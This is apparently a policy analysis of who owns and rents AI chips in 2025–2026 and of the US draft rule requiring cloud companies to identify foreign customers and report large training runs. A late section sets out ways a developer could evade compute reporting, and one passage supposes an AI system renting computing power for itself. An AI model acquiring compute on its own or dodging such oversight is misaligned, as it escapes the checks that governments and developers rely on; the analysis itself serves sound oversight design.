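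Anthropic, which had long rented TPUs through Google's cloud, placed orders worth $21 billion with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. In March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPU computing power for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this equals about 600,000 TPUv7s, assuming that each draws about 1,700 watts including its share of the server and other equipment, and expects them to make up 10 to 20% of the year's production. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, far more than CoreWeave's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

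It's less clear that Anthropic will own them. Epoch AI treats the orders as purchases, but notes that they seem to be for a data centre that the company Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, under a complicated ownership structure. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* attributes what is apparently the same gigawatt to an agreement with Google Cloud, which sounds more like renting. A possession rule would have to specify whether the holder is the company that paid for the chips, the one that owns the building or the one that operates the machines.

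In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom put the figure at roughly 3.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. If the new chips were no more efficient than the TPUv7, that would power about 2 million chips, or 4.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing capacity as Google held at the end of 2025. Newer chips should do more with the same power.

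Google also began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, did not name the customers and described the revenue so far as small. Three months later, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reported that TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud revenue. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said it had more than 100 significant TPU customers, including those that rent the chips.

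Other agreements put TPUs in the hands of other cloud companies:

- Blackstone, an investment firm, is setting up a TPU cloud company with Google. Google's *Blackstone will create a new TPU cloud in a joint venture* gives its planned capacity as 500 megawatts in 2027, with Google supplying chips, software and services. Blackstone will be the majority owner, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*.
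- Oracle (2026) announced in October that it would offer TPUs through its cloud. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) adds that this will make Oracle the first hyperscaler besides Google to do so, but that the companies have not disclosed how many chips are involved.
- Google has an agreement with Crux AI, which provides AI infrastructure, to offer TPU systems to customers.

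Meta is a different kind of customer because it has no cloud business. Its data centres now run AI models on TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

These deals differ in whether rules on hyperscalers would still cover the chips. TPUs that move from Google to Oracle stay within the five hyperscalers, so a rule on all five still covers them. TPUs that Meta owns also stay within the five, but a rule that applies only to cloud companies would not cover them. The Blackstone venture is outside the five. Its 500 megawatts would power nearly 300,000 TPUv7 chips, or about 680,000 H100-equivalents. The venture has not yet opened, but that many chips would make it one of the larger owners outside the hyperscalers, at least by 2025 standards.

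Sales to outsiders make a purchase register more useful, because there are now ordinary sales to record, but they also make a possession rule harder to enforce, because there are more holders to find. The register would have to cover both Google and Broadcom, since Anthropic ordered from Broadcom while other customers buy complete systems from Google.

Google still keeps most TPUs for its own use or to rent out. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July that the first priority was to allocate what Google needs for its own frontier models. But its product range is moving towards outside buyers. In November Google added two TPU systems, making four new ones in a single year (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, 2026). LeMagIT considers the latest two better suited to private data centres than to the cloud (*Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises*,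 2026).

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Amazon has the next most important programme among the hyperscalers. It designs Trainium chips and an older family, Inferentia. Epoch AI attributed all of these chips to Amazon in April 2026 because it knew of no direct sales to outsiders. They raise the same problem for a purchase rule as Google's chips, but affect a smaller part of Amazon's holdings because Amazon still got most of its computing power from Nvidia. Kurian said in September that Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of the nearest rival hyperscaler's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

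Epoch AI describes Microsoft's and Meta's chip programmes as relatively minor, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips. Epoch AI's world total leaves out both companies' designs because it covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. The omission is probably small so far. If Meta had half a million MTIA chips and each matched an H100, they would add 2.5% to the total.

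AI developers are also starting to design chips. Oracle plans to install OpenAI's Jalapeño, a processor for running finished models, in its data centres, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026). Here the tenant designs the chip and the cloud company houses it, so a rule that assumes one company both designs and owns the chips, as Google does, would not fit.

### Whether in-house chips weaken controls on buyers

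A government that relies on conditions of sale has much less leverage over a company that makes its own chips. It can tell Nvidia not to supply a buyer who refuses an inspection, but that threat would affect only about a fifth of Google's computing power, and only when Google next needed to buy. This leverage could weaken further if burdensome rules on Nvidia's customers give large companies another reason to design their own chips, which small companies can't afford to do.

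Google makes its own chips only in the sense that it designs them. It still needs a foundry to manufacture them, and it needs high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies that supply Nvidia, so the bottlenecks that Sastry and colleagues identified in chipmaking apply to TPUs as well. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI says that Google installs large numbers of GPUs because it doesn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centres, even though TPUs suit it better. This suggests that Google can't expand its TPU supply at will.

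The reply is right that a government able to limit the output of TSMC or the memory makers could limit how many chips Google gets. But those factories are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States would need their governments' help or would have to apply its own law abroad. Cutting off supply is also a very blunt way to make Google file a report. And foundries and memory makers know even less than Nvidia does about who ends up using a chip, so controls on them wouldn't provide the information that an owner has.

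Broadcom is a more practical place to start, because it is an American company that delivers finished TPUs and knows whether they went to Google or to Anthropic. If Broadcom had to report its deliveries and owners had to declare the chips they hold, a regulator could check one set of figures against the other. It would be better for the law to cover any company that delivers finished AI chips than to name Broadcom, because Google could choose another partner or do more of the work itself.

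## OpenAI and Anthropic: the heaviest users rent

OpenAI probably used slightly more computing power at the end of 2025 than Google's own AI laboratory, although it rents nearly all of it. Anthropic, another tenant, came third. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers, covering research, training and inference (running finished models for users):

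| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (millions) | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's own |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch AI has to guess what share of the parent companies' chips these labs get. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 46%, with a range of 32% to 67%.

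### From electricity to computing power

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity year by year. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting the last figure into chips depends on what it measures. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI meant the power its computing equipment draws, and 10% likely that it included cooling and the rest of the building. After small allowances for rounding and error, the central estimate is 1.95 gigawatts.

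The result also depends on the kind of chip. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A newer Nvidia GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s equals about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI does not publish its mix of chips. Because it mostly rents on contracts lasting several years, Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year match what Nvidia was selling at about that time, with a delay for installation. This works out at about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

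1,950 × 890 ≈ 1.74 million

As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker. It starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure that OpenAI gave its investors in a memo about Anthropic. Around half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which perform fewer operations per megawatt than newer Nvidia chips. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had nearly three quarters as much power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, or the memo could be wrong.

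It is also unclear who counts as the user when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably leave out this use, which could raise them by as much as 25%. Epoch AI counts the equivalent use for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for the computing power. A law with duties for "users" would have to settle the same question.

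### Less than half of the world's total

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by then, but cloud companies had not installed them all. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached a similar result from slightly earlier figures, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together using 20 to 30% and the laboratories at Google and Meta using roughly 15%.

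Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Some of it is used to select advertisements and recommend posts, which third-party analysts thought took about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Epoch AI suggests that some may also go to smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. So a register of chip owners would mostly describe computing that has little to do with the most capable models, and a regulator interested in those models would need to know who rents the chips.

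OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing power is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the two companies started with a combined 20% of the total and both kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and doubts that the growth can last that long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. But even a few more years of it would leave the two companies using a much larger share of the world's computing power while owning very little of it.

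### Who rents from whom

OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle's deal is worth $300 billion over several years, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave expands OpenAI pact with new $6.5 billion contract* (2025). CoreWeave signed three contracts with OpenAI in 2025, together worth up to about $22.4 billion.

Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025 were Amazon and Google. Amazon built a campus in Indiana that Anthropic probably has largely to itself. By the end of 2025 the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. That would put 40% of Anthropic's computing power on a single site owned by Amazon.

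That concentration did not last, because Anthropic ran short of computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in early 2026 its revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80 times a year, when it had planned for ten (quoted in Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). In May it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Under the terms in SpaceX's share prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In August Hsiao (2026) described a six-year agreement to rent from Nscale, a neocloud, at a planned campus in West Virginia (*Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*).

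SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026, for $920 million a month. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, yet it will rent these from a company with a competing AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates SpaceX's own fleet at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A rule that named only the five American hyperscalers would not cover SpaceX, CoreWeave or Nscale, although all three have contracts to supply OpenAI or Anthropic.

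### One set of chips, three companies

Sometimes there is another company between the owner and the user. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) cites unnamed sources for an arrangement in which CoreWeave would supply computing power built on Nvidia's chips to Google's cloud business, and Google would sell it on to OpenAI for services such as ChatGPT. The three companies declined to comment. If the sources are right, what a government learned would depend on which transaction its rule covered:

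| Transaction | What the supplier could report | What it could not report |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or a server maker sells to CoreWeave | CoreWeave is the buyer | That Google and OpenAI are involved |
| CoreWeave rents to Google | Google is the customer, with a given number of chips and hours | That OpenAI is the user |
| Google rents to OpenAI | OpenAI is the customer, with a given number of chips and hours | What OpenAI rents from others, and what it does with the chips |

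A register of chip purchases would show only that CoreWeave bought the chips. If CoreWeave had to check its customers, it would check Google, which would pass, and it wouldn't have to identify OpenAI unless the rule also required it to ask for whom Google is renting. Only Google's records connect these chips with OpenAI, and Google doesn't own them. A rule for hyperscalers would therefore cover this arrangement only if it applied to them as suppliers of computing power, not just as owners of chips.

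Nesting also makes reporting thresholds less reliable. Suppose CoreWeave rents 40,000 H100s directly to OpenAI and another 40,000 to Google, which rents them to OpenAI, and that cloud companies must report any customer with at least 60,000, the number in Heim and colleagues' example of a large training run. CoreWeave has two customers with 40,000 each and Google has one, so neither company reports that OpenAI has 80,000. If the government lowers the threshold to 30,000, it receives three reports that add up to 120,000 chips, because the chips rented through Google are counted twice. To count correctly, it would need every report to identify the cluster and state whether the customer is reselling it. The problem is worse for inference than for training, because a developer can spread users' requests over many sites more easily than it can split a training run.

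CoreWeave's accounts suggest that it does much of its business renting to other cloud companies. Microsoft provided about 62% of its revenue in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers provided 45% and 20%, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI.

Nvidia knows that much of the demand for its chips comes from its customers' customers, but it discloses little detail about this. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it said that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia didn't name the company or give a percentage, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

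### What cloud companies know about their tenants

The best evidence on what a cloud company learns about an AI developer comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It did so without bringing a case against them. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had reportedly invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), leaves out confidential details, often does not identify the company concerned, and takes no position on whether anyone broke the law.

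Several of the contracts restricted the developers' dealings with other cloud companies. Microsoft was publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Changing providers was also slow for technical reasons. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

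The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services, a practice FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little by building for its partner, since it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the partner failed to pay.

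The findings on what cloud companies learn about AI developers matter most to a government that wants to use those companies as observers. At least one cloud company received weekly revenue figures and customer numbers from its partner developer, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Some cloud companies learned the specifications of new models and the methods used to develop them. At least one partnership let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company valued its partner developer as a guide to the AI infrastructure it would need in several years.

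This is far more information than the billing records that Heim and colleagues relied on. It would help an inspector learn the purpose of a training run as well as its size. But the cloud companies obtained most of it as investors and technical partners, and a company that only rents out chips has no such rights. In CoreWeave's case, the customer invested in the provider when OpenAI took a $350 million stake in March 2025.

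The study also shows that a government can get this information without a new law aimed at chip buyers. But the process was slow, with the companies supplying information until September 2024 and staff publishing their findings a year after the orders. A developer can rent an entire data centre within a month, so a regulator would need regular reports.

### How the contracts have changed since the study

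Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive provider of data centres in January 2025, and the two companies loosened their ties further in April 2026. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products still appear first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft is still a major shareholder.

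Amazon, Anthropic's partner in the FTC's study, now has a similar relationship with OpenAI. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon. Anthropic has also spread its business across providers, and at the full rate it pays SpaceX more in six months than the combined minimum it had promised Amazon and Google.

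Competition authorities have reason to welcome OpenAI's use of several clouds, because FTC staff worried that exclusive contracts would lock developers in, but it makes oversight harder. When OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's records could have shown nearly all of OpenAI's computing. A regulator would now have to combine records from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and remove any double counting.

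### Whether a landlord makes oversight easier

Because OpenAI rents its computing capacity, it could not, unlike Google DeepMind, begin a very large training run without leaving traces in the records of another company, which has its own legal risks and sometimes a competing AI laboratory. Cloud providers can also refuse service. That is a serious threat in a tight market, because a developer that lost a large cluster would struggle to replace it, while the provider could soon find another customer. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reported that CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as "sold out" in August 2026.

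The case against relying on cloud providers such as Oracle is that they don't make the decisions that matter. OpenAI decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A law that made Oracle responsible for those decisions would require it to supervise work that it cannot see and may not understand. If Oracle were responsible only for knowing its customer, it could comply fully while OpenAI did something dangerous.

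Landlords may also be reluctant to act on what they know. CoreWeave got about 65% of its revenue from two customers in early 2026, and it relies on customers for money to build. In the third quarter of 2026, customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operations brought in (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). A company in that position is unlikely to cut off a major tenant on suspicion. SpaceX can end its contract more easily because of its 90-day clause, but it would give up $15 billion a year by doing so. A government that wants landlords to refuse service would probably have to order them to, and protect them from breach-of-contract claims.

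The case for using cloud providers to check what their customers report is stronger than the case for having them police those customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are no harder to find than the hyperscalers, so a government can regulate their training and testing directly. It could then check their reports against the providers' records. If OpenAI reported 1.7 million H100-equivalents and its suppliers' records added up to 2.5 million, an inspector would know that something was missing. Providers are most useful when the government does not yet know which developer to look for, since their customer lists may be the only place where a new one appears, but this works only if small providers keep such lists too.

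### Plans to own chips

A developer that bought its own chips would no longer need to rent them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced projects that sound like steps in that direction. Anthropic (2025) called its plan for data centres with Fluidstack in Texas and New York a $50 billion investment, and it has since ordered TPUs. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, describes a deal for generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, more than all of Anthropic's computing equipment was thought to use at the end of 2025. OpenAI has designed its own chip.

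So far, little of this has turned into ownership. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing. That would cover less than 12 days of Anthropic's full rent to SpaceX. It also could not have covered much of the $21 billion in TPU orders, so by the end of June either most of those chips had not arrived or someone else was paying for them. At the end of June, Anthropic had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. OpenAI's own chip will go into Oracle's data centres, and OpenAI will lease its planned campus in Ohio.

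More companies are also renting out computing capacity. SpaceX built Colossus for its own laboratory and now rents part of it to rivals, and Epoch AI thinks Meta may also start renting out capacity. This suggests that developers will depend on other companies' chips for years, but less on the companies that supplied them in 2024.

The kind of landlord may change sooner. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, will own and fund new American data centres for Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic has also held early talks about leasing up to 1 gigawatt directly from a data centre developer, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers.

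In such a building, Anthropic could operate the chips itself, whether it bought them or leased them from a finance company. Its chip leases appear to run for about five years, which is most of a chip's useful life, so the legal owner might never handle the chips. A rule on chip owners would then apply to an investor who knows that Anthropic is leasing the chips and how much it pays. The building's owner would know how much electricity Anthropic used. Neither would have the records a cloud company keeps of which chips ran, for whom and for how long, so a government that wanted this information would have to get it from Anthropic.

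## The US plan to make cloud companies identify their customers

Most tenants still rent from a cloud company that keeps such records, and since 2021 the US government has been planning to make those companies identify their foreign tenants. The plan was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could obtain the provider's records. On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

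Commerce asked for comments that September, received 21, and published no draft rule for over two years. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a second requirement, that cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule of 29 January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered both requirements.

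A single rule is poorly suited to identifying both hackers and developers of large AI models. A hacker needs one cheap server for a few days, while a developer of large models needs tens of thousands of AI chips for months. To catch the hacker, the draft rule had to cover almost everything a cloud company rents out. It applied to any service that provides processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice, including free trials and services that merely relay internet traffic. Only a small share of the customers for these services rent AI chips.

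### What a provider would have had to do

A provider would first have had to check whether each new customer was foreign. For a company, it would also have had to check the beneficial owners, meaning individuals who hold at least 25% of the company or have substantial control over it. If the customer and all these owners were American, the provider had nothing more to do. The draft treated citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country as American.

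From foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider had to collect:

- name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- means of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit.

Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. The provider then had to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents or other evidence that gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. Each provider had to write down its procedure, including when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. It had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

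Each provider would have sent Commerce an annual certificate describing its procedures, its foreign resellers, its methods of detecting large training runs and the number of foreign customers it had failed to verify. The provider would have kept the customers' names until investigators requested them by legal means.

Under the draft rule, a provider had to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's contract could result in the training of a large model of the kind described in Order 14110. The report had to give the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. It also had to describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft and list any relevant security breaches in the previous four years. The draft gave no size threshold, which Commerce was to publish separately, but Order 14110 used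 10^26 operations.

"Learning" included being aware that something was highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoided the facts could not claim ignorance. In one example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor has to report if it has reason to believe that the credits will go towards a large model. Deals between cloud companies and AI developers often take this form.

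A provider could have avoided the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse. The Commerce Secretary would have judged whether the programme detected warning signs well enough, and whether the provider supervised its resellers, helped law enforcement and shared information with other providers. Exempt providers would still have had to report training runs. Commerce could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts from a particular foreign person, or from a whole country, if it found a pattern of malicious use.

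The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A large training run might use 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $260 million, so a provider that failed to report the contract could have been fined up to about $520 million.

### What is left of the plan

On 20 January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Order 14110, including its instruction to propose requiring reports on training runs. The older Order 13984 remains in force. In March 2026 the president continued the national emergency on which it is based, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the order among the measures taken under that emergency. Commerce is therefore still under instructions to propose identity checks.

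The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the draft as proposed and not enacted in March 2025. Because a draft is not binding, American cloud companies have never had to follow these procedures. If Commerce did finish the rule under the surviving order alone, it would have firm authority for the half aimed at hackers but much weaker authority for the half aimed at AI. A president could restore the authority for the AI half with a new order, since both orders drew on the same emergency powers.

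### The case for making cloud companies do this

Egan and Heim (2023) argued for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, shortly before Order 14110. US export controls at the time stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting them, and American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting. Some members of Congress wanted to ban such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a ban would cause American companies to lose customers and encourage China to build its own capacity.

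They preferred supervised renting to chip exports, because a cloud provider can see how much each customer uses and cut anyone off, while the buyer of an exported chip can combine it with others undetected. A government could therefore let a foreign university rent a hundred chips and stop a military laboratory from renting fifty thousand.

Egan and Heim proposed a much narrower scheme than the Commerce draft. It would apply only above a threshold of total computation, set high enough to exclude almost everyone except the developers of the most capable models. Providers would report customers who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. Egan and Heim also wanted the checks to confirm that a customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent computing power for itself.

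Heim and colleagues developed this into four roles for cloud companies. As securers, they protect a developer's finished model from theft. As record keepers, they store data on how much computing power each customer used. As verifiers, they check what a customer has declared, for example that it is training several small models rather than one large one. As enforcers, they slow down or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

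Cloud companies are much readier for some of these roles than for others. They already keep the records and close accounts when customers don't pay. Their security is good enough to stop ordinary criminals but almost certainly not a foreign state's hackers. Verification is the least developed of the four roles, and the Commerce draft required little beyond identity checks. The draft also gave providers no general power to stop a dangerous training run. They could refuse service only to foreigners, and only because of past malicious use.

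### What a provider can find out without reading the customer's work

A cloud company normally has no access to its customers' code and data, and customers would leave if it did. It can still learn a good deal from outside. This table draws on the review of providers' data by Heim and colleagues:

| Evidence | What it can show | Whether a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Who is renting | Often |
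| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Electricity use, traffic between servers | Whether the work looks like training | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Roughly how much computation took place | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code and training data | What the model learned, and which tests it took | The provider does not normally see this |

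The Commerce draft centres on identity checks, which rely on the evidence that is easiest to fake. Customers can't fake the number of chips they rent, because they have to rent chips to use them. This is an argument for starting with the largest bills and thoroughly investigating the few customers behind them, as banks do with risky clients, instead of lightly checking every foreign customer.

Billing data gives only an upper limit on the computing power a customer used to train any one model. A customer with 60,000 chips for 90 days may have trained one large model or fifty small ones, or may have been answering users' questions. Hardware data helps distinguish these cases. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a program trained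 on hardware data from over 3,000 jobs told ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy.

That result is less useful than it sounds. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of machine, and none of the customers was trying to hide anything. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when an error means reporting an innocent company to the government. The patterns also change as training methods change. Reinforcement learning, for example, can look a lot like everyday use because the model produces many answers and learns from the successful ones.

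A provider might one day check a developer's training data or safety tests using confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip confirms a fact about a job without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 has such an area. But in 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for such checks at full scale, so a regulator who wanted to know what was in a model would still have had to ask the developer.

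### Four ways round the scheme

To keep the 90-day run on 60,000 H100s out of any report, a foreign developer could rent 60,000 chips from each of three companies in turn, for 30 days at a time, and move the partly trained model from one to the next. Each company would record only a third of the computation. Heim and colleagues propose recording the rate of computation as well as the total, because each company would see 60,000 chips working at once.

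The developer could instead rent 20,000 chips from each of the three companies for the whole 90 days. Each company would then see a third of the actual rate and total, and only someone who combined the three companies' records would notice. Training would be slower and harder to organise, because it works best when the chips are close together. Heim and colleagues add that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to split the work among more than ten companies to stay below it.

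This reply works only for runs far above the threshold, because a run 50% over it can be split between just two companies. It also depends on few companies being able to supply so many chips. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when the world has over 20 million H100-equivalents and dozens of neoclouds. The Commerce draft included no way to combine records from different providers, and cloud companies that pooled customer information might break competition law.

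The draft did address resellers. It gave American resellers the same duties as other providers. A foreign reseller had to run its own identity checks and report large training runs to its American supplier, which had to pass the report on to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a foreign reseller didn't correct its failings, the supplier had to end the relationship, also within 30 days. But the supplier would never have met the reseller's customers and would depend on what the reseller told it about them. Commerce couldn't estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers keep that information secret. The draft also ignored resale between Americans, so it would not have required any reports on the chain that reportedly runs from CoreWeave through Google to OpenAI.

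A company that trains models on its own chips has no cloud provider to report it. The draft would not have covered Google DeepMind for this reason, and also because it is American. Nor would it have covered a foreign company that bought its own servers, although export controls might stop it from buying them. It probably wouldn't have covered a developer that leases chips from a finance company and runs them itself either, since the draft's definition is written for customers who don't manage the hardware. Heim and colleagues compare this problem to a corporation owning its own bank, and would send in inspectors if necessary.

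Finally, the developer could rent from a foreign cloud company. The draft covered foreign companies that rented out machines in the United States, but not those whose machines were elsewhere, even if all the chips came from Nvidia. It also exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, after commenters argued that including them would go beyond Order 13984. An American company might therefore have been able to serve foreign customers through a subsidiary in Ireland or Singapore that owned its own data centre, without identifying them to the draft's standard.

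### Privacy, small companies and customers who leave

i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for the internet infrastructure industry, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the draft's effects on companies, internet users' privacy and national security. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, supported the goal but said the proposed means would be ineffective. Commenters had already warned Commerce in 2021 that skilled hackers know how to get past identity checks.

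On privacy, Heim and colleagues reply that rules for the largest AI customers concern companies, whose data has less legal protection than individuals' data. This defends their own proposal well but not the Commerce draft, which would have made providers question all their customers, including Americans, to find out which were foreign. The draft did require providers to protect the records and limit access to them. But storing payment details and access times for millions of people is itself a risk, and the records would tempt the same hackers the rule was meant to catch.

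Foreign customers also have reason to worry because the US government could obtain the data. In 2022 it used its foreign intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a European customer to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the US government. That might satisfy a close ally, but it would be slower and wouldn't cover customers from countries that don't cooperate.

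The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them a total of $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many telecommunications resellers also resell cloud services. At the upper end, the average is about $93,000 per company, which is negligible for Microsoft but could be a large part of a ten-employee reseller's profits. Commerce allowed resellers to adopt their supplier's procedures but refused to exempt small companies, because hackers would move to them.

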